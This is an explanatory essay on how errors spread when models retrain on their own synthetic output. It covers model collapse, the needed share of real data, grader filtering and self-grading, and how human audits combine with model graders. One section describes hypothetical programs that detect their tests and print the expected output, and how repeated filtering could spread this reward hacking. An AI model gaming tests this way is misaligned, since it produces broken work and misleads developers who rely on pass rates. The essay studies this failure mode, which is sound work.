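Old errors fade only if something corrects them in every generation. Bertrand and colleagues (2023) studied image generators that retrain on a constant mix of real and synthetic data. According to Dohmatob and colleagues' summary, a generator trained only on synthetic data probably degenerates, while one trained with a high enough share of real data can, under certain technical conditions, stay close to the truth. The formula for G gives a rough threshold for that share. The synthetic share, 1 − r, must be below 1/k. If k is 1, any amount of real data is enough. If k is 1.5, as in the earlier example, more than a third of the training set must be real.

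It also matters whether the real data are new. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) compared training loops that used no real data, the same real data in every generation, or new real data in each generation. They concluded that models need enough fresh real data in every generation to keep their quality and diversity.

The averaging model shows why. Suppose that every training set has the same size, with one fifth real items and the rest from the latest model, and set the squared error of a model trained on a full set of real items to 1. The gain is 0.8 whether the real items are new in each generation or always the same. With new items, the long-run squared error V satisfies V = 0.8²V + 1, so it is about 2.8. With the same items, it is about 7.2. Sampling error in the real items accounts for 5 of this, because they make up only a fifth of a full set. That error does not average out, since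 the same items return in every generation. Noise in the synthetic items adds the other 2.2.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, asked how little outside data is enough to hold errors down. In their simplest example, which is equivalent to tossing coins, a model estimates how often a coin lands heads, generates new tosses at that rate, then repeats the process with those tosses. Nothing corrects the random fluctuations, so eventually a round comes up all heads or all tails, and the model can never produce the other side again. With 1,000 tosses per round, this takes on the order of 1,000 rounds. If the loop starts at 60% heads, it has a 60% chance of ending at all heads.

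Including one real data point in every round prevents this, no matter how many synthetic points accompany it. *Physical Review Letters* published a version of the paper in May 2026. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* describes the result as adding a single human-made data point to a model's training data, but adding one point once is not enough because, under the equations, a new point is needed each time the model retrains.

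The models also remain imprecise. Under Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, they are spread around the truth in the long run about as widely as estimates made from two real observations. The averaging model gives a similar result. If each round includes r real items and they are a small share of the data, the squared error is about 1/(2r), the same as from 2r real items alone. The error floor therefore depends on how many fresh real items arrive per generation, and adding synthetic data doesn't lower it. Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee developers an accurate model. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the models they solved.

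### A real share that shrinks to zero

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, ask whether a model can keep improving by training on its own output. They start from the premise that a model which learns to imitate its predecessor perfectly ends up identical to it. Imitation alone therefore doesn't steer a model toward improvement, which must come from something else in the training loop, such as real data, experiments or an independent test.

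Zenil and colleagues represent real data by a share α that pulls each model towards the truth. The remaining discrepancy is multiplied by 1 − α in every generation, which is the factor 1 − r in the formula for G. They argue that the loop does not necessarily degenerate if α goes to zero, because the outcome depends on the sum of the shares over all generations.

If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit. After 99 generations, 1% of the original discrepancy is left. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the discrepancy never falls below half its original size.

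This calculation leaves out sampling noise. With noise included, their sufficient condition for the error to vanish also requires the number of real items per generation to grow without limit. One real item per generation doesn't meet that condition, which fits the lasting imprecision in the coin example.

Zenil and colleagues add that the share of real data can be the wrong thing to measure. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself, because the rules determine who won.

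### Fresh data on top of old data

Real and synthetic text both keep being added to the web, and little disappears. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) analyses this case. Each generation adds new real and synthetic data in a fixed proportion, and the next model trains on everything so far. The paper assumes that the model's error on purely real data would shrink in proportion to n⁻ᵖ, where n is the number of items, and that the error of a mixture is no larger than the average error of its parts.

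Under these assumptions the error goes to zero. After t generations it is at most proportional to the larger of t⁻ᵖ and t⁻ᵅ, where α is again the real share (if p and α are equal, there is an extra logarithmic factor). For many simple estimators p is 0.5. With purely real data, cutting the error to a tenth would then take 100 generations. With a real share of 20%, the theorem guarantees the same reduction only after about 100,000 generations. This is an upper bound, so the error may shrink faster.

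The guaranteed decline in error is this slow because the synthetic part of the training set contains the output of every earlier model, so one new generation barely changes the average of that data. If errors pass to the next model only through these stored outputs, the error of generation t + 1 is 1 − α/(t + 1) times that of generation t. At the tenth generation, with a real share of 20%, this factor is about 0.98, whereas the formula for G would give 0.8.

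The theorem also implies that if the real data have a constant bias, the models converge to that bias at the same speed. For example, more human-written pages that give the wrong year for the bridge would make the models settle on that year.

### Why these results are compatible

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from different rules for handling the data. The table shows the error under four of these rules for the averaging model with k = 1, relative to the error of a first model trained only on real data.

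| Training data of each model | Gain per generation | Long-run squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 1 | grows by the same amount each time |
| Original real data and all synthetic batches | 1 | at most 1.645 times the first model's |
| Latest synthetic batch with 20% fresh real data | 0.8 | about 2.8 times the first model's |
| All earlier data plus a new batch with 20% fresh real data | below 1, approaching 1 | falls towards zero |

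A lower gain doesn't guarantee a lower error. The loop with a gain of 0.8 ends up less accurate than the loop that keeps its old data and has a gain of 1. This is because the 0.8 loop's training set never grows, so each generation adds as much sampling noise as the last. However, only the 0.8 loop recovers from a disturbance.

"Collapse" also has different meanings in these papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, while in the coin example it means a loss of variety. Yi and colleagues define it as a long-run error above the starting value. By that definition, even accumulation ends in collapse, because its long-run error is 1.645 and the starting value is 1.

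### Three rounds of self-training with OLMo-2

Most of the experiments behind this theory used small models. Live Science notes that nobody has seen collapse in a deployed system. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to current practice. It used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose original training data are public.

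In each of three rounds, the current model wrote one billion tokens, and the researchers continued its pretraining on that text. The prompt was either empty or a prefix of 3 or 64 tokens sampled from the original corpus. After each round, the researchers measured the model's perplexity on that corpus (lower is better) and its average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

| Model and real prefix | Perplexity at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average score, start to round 3 |
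|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 11.04 | 11.34 | 11.65 | 11.84 | 59.9 to 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 11.04 | 11.64 | 11.79 | 11.99 | 59.9 to 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 11.04 | 11.50 | 11.79 | 12.01 | 59.9 to 59.0 |
| 13B, none | 9.61 | 9.32 | 9.96 | 10.24 | 65.3 to 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 9.61 | 9.64 | 9.86 | 10.07 | 65.3 to 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 9.61 | 9.63 | 9.88 | 10.12 | 65.3 to 63.6 |

All six runs ended worse than they began, though scores fell by only one or two points. Nakamura and colleagues write that perplexity never improved, but their table shows that it did in the first round of the 13B model without a prefix.

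The damage didn't clearly accelerate. Training loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) rose by 0.027, 0.027 and 0.015 in the three rounds for the 7B model without a prefix, and by 0.003, 0.026 and 0.023 for the 13B model with 64-token prefixes. Errors could be building up steadily at a gain near 1, or the gain could be below 1, in which case they would eventually level off. Three rounds are too few to tell, and there was no second run with a different starting error to compare.

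The researchers also tried a filter on the first round of the 7B model without a prefix. The model wrote three billion tokens, and they kept the one billion with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the model itself. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, against 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 before training. Keeping the middle third prevented the small loss in score but brought no gain, and perplexity was slightly worse with every filter than without one. This isn't surprising, because the model's own perplexity contains no outside information about whether a text is right.

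To rule out a fault in the training settings, the researchers continued the pretraining on a billion real tokens instead of synthetic text. This raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 with one corpus and 66.3 with another. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3 with one corpus and fell to 65.1 with the other, compared with 64.5 after training on synthetic text. Part of its decline on synthetic text may therefore come from the extra training itself. The starting perplexities in this comparison, 11.43 and 10.50, differ from those in the main experiment, so small differences in perplexity deserve little weight.

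The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the synthetic text with the original corpus. For the 7B model without a prefix, GPT-4o picked the original in 86% of pairs after one round and 98% after three. With 64-token prefixes of real text, it did so in 79% and 84%. The prefixes kept the text closer to human quality in GPT-4o's judgement, but they didn't stop the model's perplexity from getting worse. The researchers found no consistent link between the diversity of the synthetic text and the benchmark scores, and they blame poor scores on the text's quality.

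Nakamura and colleagues conclude that naive self-training inherently leads to collapse, and that reported cases of self-improvement probably succeeded because human designers brought "external intelligence" into the pipeline. The experiment supports the claim about naive self-training, at least for models of this size. It didn't test the explanation for self-improvement, because no run used such a pipeline. No run mixed whole real documents into the synthetic text either, so the experiment can't show how much real data would have stopped the decline.

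### Reworded text

Synthetic text can also help pretraining, as NVIDIA's quiz questions from Wikipedia did. The OLMo-2 models wrote from memory or from a few dozen real tokens, whereas a model that rewords a page can use the whole page. If the page says that a bridge opened in 1931, the model only has to copy the year, so it is less likely to introduce an error. NVIDIA also used different models to write the questions and to learn from them. NVIDIA's result is therefore compatible with OLMo-2's decline, and doesn't show that a model can improve by training on text it wrote from memory.

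The formula for G counts a reworded page as fully synthetic, which makes the gain look too high. One could correct for this by adding c, the share of a synthetic item's content that its source document determines. Only the rest can carry the generator's own errors, so the factor (1 − r) becomes (1 − r)(1 − c). If 20% of the data is real and c is 0.9, a value made up for illustration, the factor falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The correction applies only to errors that the source can prevent. A correct date on the page doesn't stop a model from adding a false explanation to it, and if the page itself is wrong, rewording it spreads the mistake.

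### Which real data count

Like k and f/t, r needs a separate value for each error class, because a single factor of 1 − r assumes that real data counter every error equally. A training set that is 20% real may not contain a single human-written page about the bridge. For that error class r is 0, and with a k of 1.5 the gain is 1.5, although the average for the whole pipeline would be 1.2. For a famous bridge, 90% of the relevant items may be real, which gives a gain of 0.15 with the same k. The value of r is probably lowest for obscure facts, where people have written little and a model can easily produce more.

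Data that a developer labels as real may come from a model. Dey and Donoho stress how hard it is to tell real and synthetic data apart. If models wrote a quarter of the items labeled real, a nominal 20% share of real data is actually 15%, and the factor is 0.85 instead of 0.8. Those items could contain the same mistakes as the synthetic data, especially if related models wrote both.

The real share, r, also depends on how much training each item gets. If 20% of the items are real, showing the model each real item four times and each synthetic item once raises the real share of training to 50%, which cuts the factor in the formula from 0.8 to 0.5. This repetition can make the model's own errors fade faster, but it can't bring the error floor below what the real items allow, because they still have the same gaps and mistakes.

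## How much does a model grader hold errors down?

Real data can't correct an error on a question they don't cover, but a grader may still reject it. In a pipeline with a grader, no real data and no audits, the error gain is

G = kf/t

As before, f is the share of wrong items that the grader accepts, t is the share of correct items it accepts, and k is the transmission factor. This formula covers one generation. Over many generations, the grader's own mistakes also shape the training data, even if the first model never made them.

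### A pull towards the grader's centre

Yi and colleagues worked out how much a grader holds errors down in linear regression. They represent each rule the model could learn as a point in space, and the grader's knowledge as a ball in that space. The centre of the ball is the grader's own version of the true rule, and the radius sets how strict the grader is. The true rule lies inside the ball, but usually not at its centre.

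The grader never reveals the centre or the radius. It accepts an item if the item's label differs from the centre's prediction by at most the radius times the size of the input, plus an allowance for ordinary noise. In each round, the next model trains only on the accepted items.

For example, suppose models estimate a single number whose true value is 10. The grader, whose centre is 10.5, accepts every value between 8.5 and 12.5. The first model's estimate is 9, and it generates values scattered around 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The grader rejects many low values and almost no high ones, so the accepted values average 9.51, which becomes the next model's estimate. The following estimates are 9.79, 9.97 and 10.10, and they keep rising towards 10.5.

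The error shrinks from 1 to 0.03 in three rounds, then grows to 0.5, so a test that stopped after three rounds would make the grader look almost perfect. If the first model had started at exactly 10, filtering would only have made the model worse.

The paper's main theorem is that a suitable retraining procedure multiplies the distance to the grader's centre by a constant factor ρ below 1 in every round, apart from sampling noise. With ρ = 0.8, about 11% of the original distance is left after ten rounds. The noise disappears if the number of accepted items per round grows without limit.

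In terms of the error gain, if Δ is the distance between the grader's centre and the truth, the single-number version gives approximately

next error = ρ × error + (1 − ρ)Δ

So G is ρ, the new errors b are (1 − ρ)Δ, and the error floor, b/(1 − G), is Δ. The model's own errors fade, and the grader's error replaces them. A stricter grader lowers ρ, so the old errors fade faster, but it also raises b by just enough to keep the floor at Δ.

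Filtering can still help a lot at first. Yi and colleagues split the error after one round into three parts. The first is noise from the limited number of synthetic items, which developers can reduce by generating more. The second is what remains of the first model's random error, which filtering reduces. The third is bias, which filtering adds if the grader's centre differs from the true value. A round of retraining improves the model if the random error falls by more than the other two parts add. Even with a perfect grader and unlimited synthetic data, one round removes only part of the first model's error.

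### Three experiments with a fixed grader

The paper's first experiment was a simulated regression. With 100 real and 800 synthetic items, one round of filtered retraining improved the model when the grader's bias was small and made it worse when the bias was large. Over 60 rounds, as the number of items rose from 100 to 5,500, the models moved to the biased grader's own centre, and they reached it sooner when the grader was stricter.

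The second used handwritten digits. An image generator started from only 500 real pictures. In each of 40 rounds, a grader scored the generated digits for realism, and the next generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The best generator reached 21.17, against 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality got much worse.

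The strongest grader was trained on all 60,000 real images, so information from them reached the generator through the grader's selections. The result therefore doesn't show that 500 images are nearly as useful as 60,000. With graders trained on fewer real images, image quality stopped improving early, and in some cases it ended up worse than at the start.

In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of a collection of news summaries, then retrained it for 15 rounds on its own summaries, keeping only the eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries of the same articles. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas they stayed near their starting value without filtering. The grader relied on human-written summaries, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a language model judges the summaries.

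### When stricter filtering makes a model worse

In the single-number version, the speed of the pull depends on the width of the accepted band relative to the scatter of the model's output. The table gives exact values for a model already close to the grader's centre.

| Band on each side of the centre, in standard deviations of the output | Share of items accepted | Distance left after one round |
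|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% |
| 1 | 68% | 29% |
| 2 | 95% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97% |

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, prove a similar result for regression with a grader that accepts an item if its distance from the true answer is below a threshold. The first model's error shrinks geometrically over the rounds if the threshold is small relative to the random scatter of the generated answers, but cannot fall quickly if the threshold is large.

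Some scatter is therefore useful. Sheen and Zhou compare it to a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves the grader little to choose from. Too much scatter raises the prediction error, which in their analysis is lowest at an intermediate level.

The geometric result holds when training updates all of the model's parameters. Developers often save memory by updating only some parameters and freezing the rest. The prediction error then falls at first as the grader gets stricter, but later rises. This happens because the frozen parameters still contain errors, which act like noise when the other parameters are fitted to the accepted answers. A stricter grader accepts fewer answers, so this noise averages out less. With full updating, a stricter grader also accepts fewer answers, but the errors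 in them shrink enough to make up for the smaller number.

This grader has no bias, so all the harm comes from lost data. Real graders can cause harm through both bias and lost data, and a developer who sees quality fall after tightening a filter may not know which is the cause.

### Why the threshold is f/t = 1

Regression errors are distances, but many graders deal with answers that are simply right or wrong. The formula for the error rate among accepted items, q, becomes simpler when written as odds, the number of wrong items for each correct one:

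q/(1 − q) = (f/t) × e/(1 − e)

Each pass through the grader multiplies the odds of an error by f/t. If the next model reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data, the same multiplication happens in every generation. Errors then shrink toward zero whenever f/t is below 1, however common they are at the start. For example, a model that is wrong 90% of the time has odds of error of 9 to 1. If f/t is 0.5, the odds fall to 4.5, 2.25, 1.1 and then 0.56, which is an error rate of 36% after four rounds.

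The breakdown point of Feng and colleagues is a stricter condition because their classifier trains only once, so errors must be a minority after one round of filtering. If the generator is wrong 90% of the time, f/t must be below one ninth. A ratio just below 1 is enough only if the generator is right at least half the time.

Feng and colleagues also tested imperfect graders on a harder task. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values. The graders accepted every correct answer and a varying share of the wrong ones. With no filtering, a new model trained on 10 million synthetic answers did worse than the model that had generated them. With a perfect grader, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 65%, equivalent to a grader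 that accepts about 54% of wrong answers. Since the generator was wrong about 80% of the time, the theory would have required a grader that accepts less than about 25% of wrong answers. One possible reason for the difference is that eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, whereas a label in a two-label task can be wrong in only one.

The same threshold applies to reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common method in which a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. On average, a correct answer scores t and a wrong one scores f. Training therefore favours correct answers if the difference

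J = t − f

is positive, and wrong answers if it is negative. Since J is positive exactly when f/t is below 1, both descriptions give the same threshold. In the theory, a positive J eventually eliminates wrong answers, and grading noise only slows this down. A grader with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

To test this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and corrupted its rewards. Accuracy on separate test problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This is good evidence for the threshold, but the corruption was random, and Li and colleagues stress that a grader's random mistakes tend to cancel out during training, while systematic ones add up.

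This also explains why a noisy grader can lead to perfect accuracy in one theory and a permanent error in the other. Rad and colleagues assume the same J for every wrong answer to a question. Suppose instead that J is positive on 97% of questions and negative on the other 3%, where the grader has the wrong answer. Training then pushes the model towards being right on the 97% and wrong on the 3%, so the model ends up with the grader's mistakes, as it does in regression.

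The theory has two further limits. If the model never produces a correct answer to a question, the grader has nothing to reward, and the question stays unsolved. And if a question has several correct answers, the one that was most common at the start replaces the others, so the error rate looks very low while the solutions become less varied.

### Answers that exploit the grader

An average f can hide a small group of wrong answers that the grader accepts more readily than correct ones. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct and the grader accepts 90% of them. Another 29% are ordinary mistakes, of which it accepts 5%. The last 1% are programs that detect the tests and print the expected output, and the grader accepts all of them. The average f is about 8%, so the grader appears to work well. If every model reproduces the mix of answers it trained on, repeated filtering has this effect:

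| Round | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Test-detecting programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 89.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 40 | 50.9% | 0% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rises quickly for two rounds, then falls for the rest of the run. The grader's acceptance rate climbs throughout because the test-detecting programs always pass, so it would mislead a developer who relied on it.

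In this example, k is 1. Optimising a model against a grader can also raise k. Li and colleagues argue that models tend to learn the simplest pattern that explains their rewards. Rewarding correct answers teaches a general skill because the reward doesn't depend on particular wording or subjects. But if a trick is simpler than the skill and earns the same reward, the model may learn the trick and apply it just as widely. For example, if the grader accepts a few programs that detect their tests, the model could learn to look for tests in every programming task. Each wrong item in the training data would then cause several wrong answers later, and k would exceed 1. This is still only an argument, because the paper doesn't measure k.

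### Can a model grade better than it generates?

For a model to improve by grading itself, it has to recognise good answers better than it produces them. Researchers call this advantage the generation-verification gap, a topic that Song and others studied in *Mind the Gap* (2024). With the symbols used here, a simple measure is e − q, the error rate of all the model's answers minus the error rate of those it accepts. It can also be written as

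e − q = e(1 − e)(t − f) / (fe + t(1 − e))

The gap is positive when t is greater than f. It is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, since there is then no mix of right and wrong answers to separate.

A model can produce good answers and still be unable to pick them out using its own probabilities. When Feng and colleagues had their eigenvalue model write 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one candidate was within 1% of the true values for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate the model assigned the highest probability was right for only 19.2%, slightly less than the 20.2% it got by writing a single answer.

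Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-grading with true labels on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out from characters' statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. Google's Gemma 3 models wrote eight answers to each puzzle and graded each answer 16 times. The researchers then trained each model to prefer answers it had usually accepted over those it had usually rejected. In a parallel run, they used the correct solutions instead of the model's verdicts.

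The 4-billion-parameter model solved 31.0% of test puzzles before training. One round of self-grading raised this to 40.7%, and one round with true labels raised it to 46.6%. Training on easy puzzles first and harder ones next gave best results of 44.8% with self-grading and 53.3% with true labels.

The effect of self-grading depended strongly on model size. It raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 7.8% to 8.4% at best and lowered it at most settings. The 12-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when it also revised its answers in response to its own criticism, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. This suggests that larger models may need outside labels less. However, the comparison for the larger model covers only one round, and the advantage of true labels grew for the smaller model as training continued.

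The researchers also measured t and f directly, using 50 correct and 50 wrong answers for each grader.

| Grader | t | f | f/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, before training | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 1 billion parameters, after one round | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 4 billion parameters, after one round | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

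Of the 47 answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted before training, 45% were wrong, compared with 50% of the whole sample. After one round of training, 9 of the 40 answers it accepted were wrong, or 23%. With samples this small, the first gap could be due to chance, but the later improvement is probably too large to be. Training on its own verdicts made the model a better grader, presumably because it had become better at the puzzles.

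Even so, the training mostly made the model more consistent. After three rounds of self-grading, the share of puzzles it solved in a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-grading mainly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. When they trained on a broader set of reasoning problems, the gains on most tests were no more than about three points.

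The quality of a grader also depends on its instructions. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model correctly judged between 68% and 90% of Knights and Knaves answers, depending on which of four prompts it was given. These figures come from only 60 questions, but they suggest that developers can change f/t considerably without training anything.

### An error gain from two starting points

The results of the Knights and Knaves study allow a rough estimate of the error gain, G, although the study wasn't designed to measure it. The researchers took one model that had trained on its own verdicts and scored 40.7%, and one that had trained on true labels and scored 46.6%, and gave both the same second round of training on harder puzzles. The share of the initial 5.9-point difference that remained after the second round is an estimate of G.

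| Grading in the second round | Start at 40.7% | Start at 46.6% | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, 50% of verdicts needed | 43.7% | 48.0% | 4.3 points |
| Self, 60% needed | 44.8% | 47.5% | 2.7 points |
| Self, 70% needed | 43.2% | 45.4% | 2.2 points |
| Self, 80% needed | 40.1% | 45.7% | 5.6 points |
| True labels | 53.3% | 53.3% | none |

With self-grading, an average of 3.7 of the 5.9 points remained, a gain of about 0.6. The difference disappeared with true labels, so the gain there was about zero. Self-grading was therefore probably subcritical on these puzzles, but much less effective than true labels at removing inherited errors.

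The estimate is crude. The scores vary by about two points between repeated tests, so each difference is uncertain, and the two starting models differed in more than their error rates. The second round also continued to train the same models, so some errors may have persisted in their parameters without passing through the data. The estimate is also an average over all puzzles, so it doesn't show the gain for each class of error, which could be above 1 for some.

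### Mistakes that grader and generator share

A grader's accuracy alone doesn't determine f. Suppose a generator and a grader each answer 90% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts an answer if it matches its own. If they make mistakes independently and each question has nine equally likely wrong answers, the grader will rarely accept the generator's wrong answers. It will often accept them if related training data led both models to the same mistakes.

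| Chance that the grader repeats a given mistake | f/t | G if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 1.23 |

The grader is right on 90% of questions in every row, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to supercritical. The only cause is how much the grader's mistakes overlap with the generator's. To predict the gain, a developer would have to test the grader on the generator's own errors, because a high score on a general benchmark could fit any of the three rows.

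Asking the same grader repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because voting removes its random mistakes but makes its systematic ones more certain. Suppose the grader accepts one wrong answer 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, and a developer keeps answers that pass at least 10 of 16 gradings. The first then gets through less than 1% of the time, and the second 82% of the time. A vote among different models would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

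Choosing a stronger or less closely related model as the grader isn't always enough either. Feng and colleagues used Llama-2 to write news summaries, then selected some for training by how predictable their wording was to a model. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections worked only about as well as random ones. Llama-2's selections worked better, and the model trained on them outperformed the original generator. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 picked summaries that were easy to learn from. The articles also came from a larger pool than the generator had trained on, so they added new information. Predictability is a poor measure of correctness, and a Llama-3 grader that checked each summary against its article might have done better. Still, the result shows that being better at a task doesn't reliably make a model a better grader.

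### Graders that change with the model

The theory of Yi and colleagues keeps the grader fixed, but developers often replace their graders with newer models. If the new grader descends from the model it grades, it can inherit that model's errors.

Suppose the next model's error is 0.8 times the current model's error plus 0.2 times the grader's. If the grader is exactly right and never changes, an initial model error of 1 shrinks by a fifth each round toward zero. Now suppose the developers also update the grader, so that its next error is half its current error plus half the model's. Even if the grader starts out exactly right, the model and the grader both settle at an error of about 0.71. The matrix for these two updates has a largest eigenvalue of exactly 1, so once the model and the grader have the same error, it stays the same size.

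Errors can also grow when a model grades its own answers. For example, a model might give the bridge's opening year as either 1913 or 1931, and accept an answer only if a fresh attempt gives the same year. The chance of acceptance for each year is then the share of the model's answers that give it, so f/t equals the odds of an error, and each round squares those odds. Over three rounds, a 40% share of answers saying 1913 falls to 31%, 16% and 4%, while a 60% share rises to 69%, 84% and 96%.

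For this error class, the gain depends on how common the mistake already is. A small increase in the mistake almost vanishes in the next round if the mistake is rare, but doubles if the two years are equally common. A pipeline could therefore be subcritical for a mistake in one generation and supercritical for it later, if something else, such as a batch of bad data, had made it more common.

Li and colleagues conclude that a grader must stay independent of the model to keep the loop open. They cite an Anthropic system in which one agent does the work and a separate, fixed agent evaluates it. This system performed much better than a single agent doing both, but it doesn't retrain its models, so the result is stronger evidence for separating the roles than for what happens over generations. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model became a better grader as it learned, whereas the judge that Li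 and colleagues retrained on its own verdicts ended up rejecting nearly everything. Developers can't tell from a changing grader's verdicts alone whether it is getting better or worse. To find out, they need a fixed set of answers that a checker or a person has separately marked as right or wrong.

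## How much do sampled human audits add?

People can give independent verdicts on only a small share of the items. A developer can use those verdicts to delete the errors people find, estimate how common errors are, or fix whatever let them through. The formula for G covers only deletion, in the factor 1 − ah.

Deletion lowers the gain (G) very little. With the earlier example's audit share (a) of 1% and hit rate (h) of 80%, G falls by 0.8%. For the mistake that the grader shares with the model, that is a drop from 1.267 to 1.257. To bring G below 1 by deletion alone, people would have to audit more than 26% of all accepted items, or over 2.6 million in a set of ten million.

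Repairing the grader also affects the items that nobody audited. If developers improve it so that it accepts 75% of the wrong items in this class instead of 95%, while still accepting 90% of the correct ones, the gain falls just below 1. NVIDIA's keyword filters against nationalistic answers worked the same way. But someone first has to find an example and recognise what it has in common with the others.

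### The chance of finding an error class

Suppose that people audit 1,000 randomly chosen items and again catch 80% of the errors they see. If an error class makes up a share p of the accepted items, they find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.8p)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Share of items in the class | Found at least once | Found at least twice | Audited items needed for a 95% chance of one find |
|---|---|---|---|
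| 1% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | about 370 |
| 0.1% | 55% | 19% | about 3,700 |
| 0.01% | 8% | 0.3% | about 37,000 |

The column for two finds matters because a single wrong date looks like a slip, and an auditor may need a second or third example to see a pattern.

A random audit is more likely to find an error class that is common now, but the damage a class does later depends on its gain. Suppose two classes each make up 0.01% of the items, one with a gain of 0.5 and the other with a gain of 3. The first audit will probably miss both. The class with a gain of 0.5 fades anyway, but the other triples in every generation. With 1,000 items audited each time, the chance of having found it is 8% after the first audit, 27% after the second, 65% after the third and 96% after the fourth. By the fourth audit it is 27 times as common as at the start, and several models have already learned it.

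Targeted sampling can help a lot. Suppose two graders disagree on 2% of the accepted items, and these disagreements include half of a class that makes up 0.01% of the whole set. The class then makes up 0.25% of the disagreements, so auditing 1,000 of them has an 86% chance of finding it, compared with 8% for a random sample of the same size. However, graders that share a mistake agree on it. If the disagreements include only 1% of the class, the chance is 4%, which is worse than for a random sample. A developer who doesn't know which case applies has good reason to divide the audit between the disagreements and a random sample.

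### Correcting a grader's count with a few human labels

Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty about the overall error rate. If auditors who catch 80% of errors find none in 1,000 items, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.37% at the 95% confidence level. A model grader can judge every item, but its error count will be biased.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two. The grader judges a large set, and people judge a small random sample that the grader has also judged. The sample shows by how much the grader's count is off, and the developer subtracts that amount:

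estimated error rate = grader's rate in the large set − (grader's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

Here is an invented example from a set of hard problems, where many accepted answers are wrong. The grader has to be a second model, because the one that filtered the set has already accepted everything in it. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the verdicts are:

| | People: wrong | People: correct |
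|---|---|---|
| Second grader: wrong | 240 | 10 |
| Second grader: correct | 60 | 690 |

People mark 30% of the sampled answers as wrong and the grader marks 25%, so the grader's figure is 5 percentage points too low. In another 100,000 answers, the grader marks 26% as wrong. Adding the 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 31%.

Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.0675/1,000 + 0.1924/100,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

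The first number under the root is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. The second is the variance of the grader's verdicts alone, which adds little to the margin because the larger set has so many answers. The 1,000 human labels on their own would give an estimate of 30%, with a margin of 2.8 points. People would have to judge about 3,000 answers to match the combined estimate's precision.

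The advantage shrinks when errors are rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 items are wrong and the grader flags 30 of these, along with 30 correct ones. The grader then disagrees with people on 40 items, which equals the number of errors, and the combined estimate is slightly less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the grader's verdicts according to how informative they are. With a weight of one half, the margin of error in this example falls from 1.2 points to 1.0. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased.

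In its basic form, prediction-powered inference assumes that the audited items come from the same distribution as the rest, that the grader was not trained on them, and that the human labels are correct. It gives an average, which can hide a class of items that the grader always accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a grader's error rates separately for each kind of output, which allows for graders that are more reliable on some kinds than on others, but a developer has to know how to divide the outputs into kinds.

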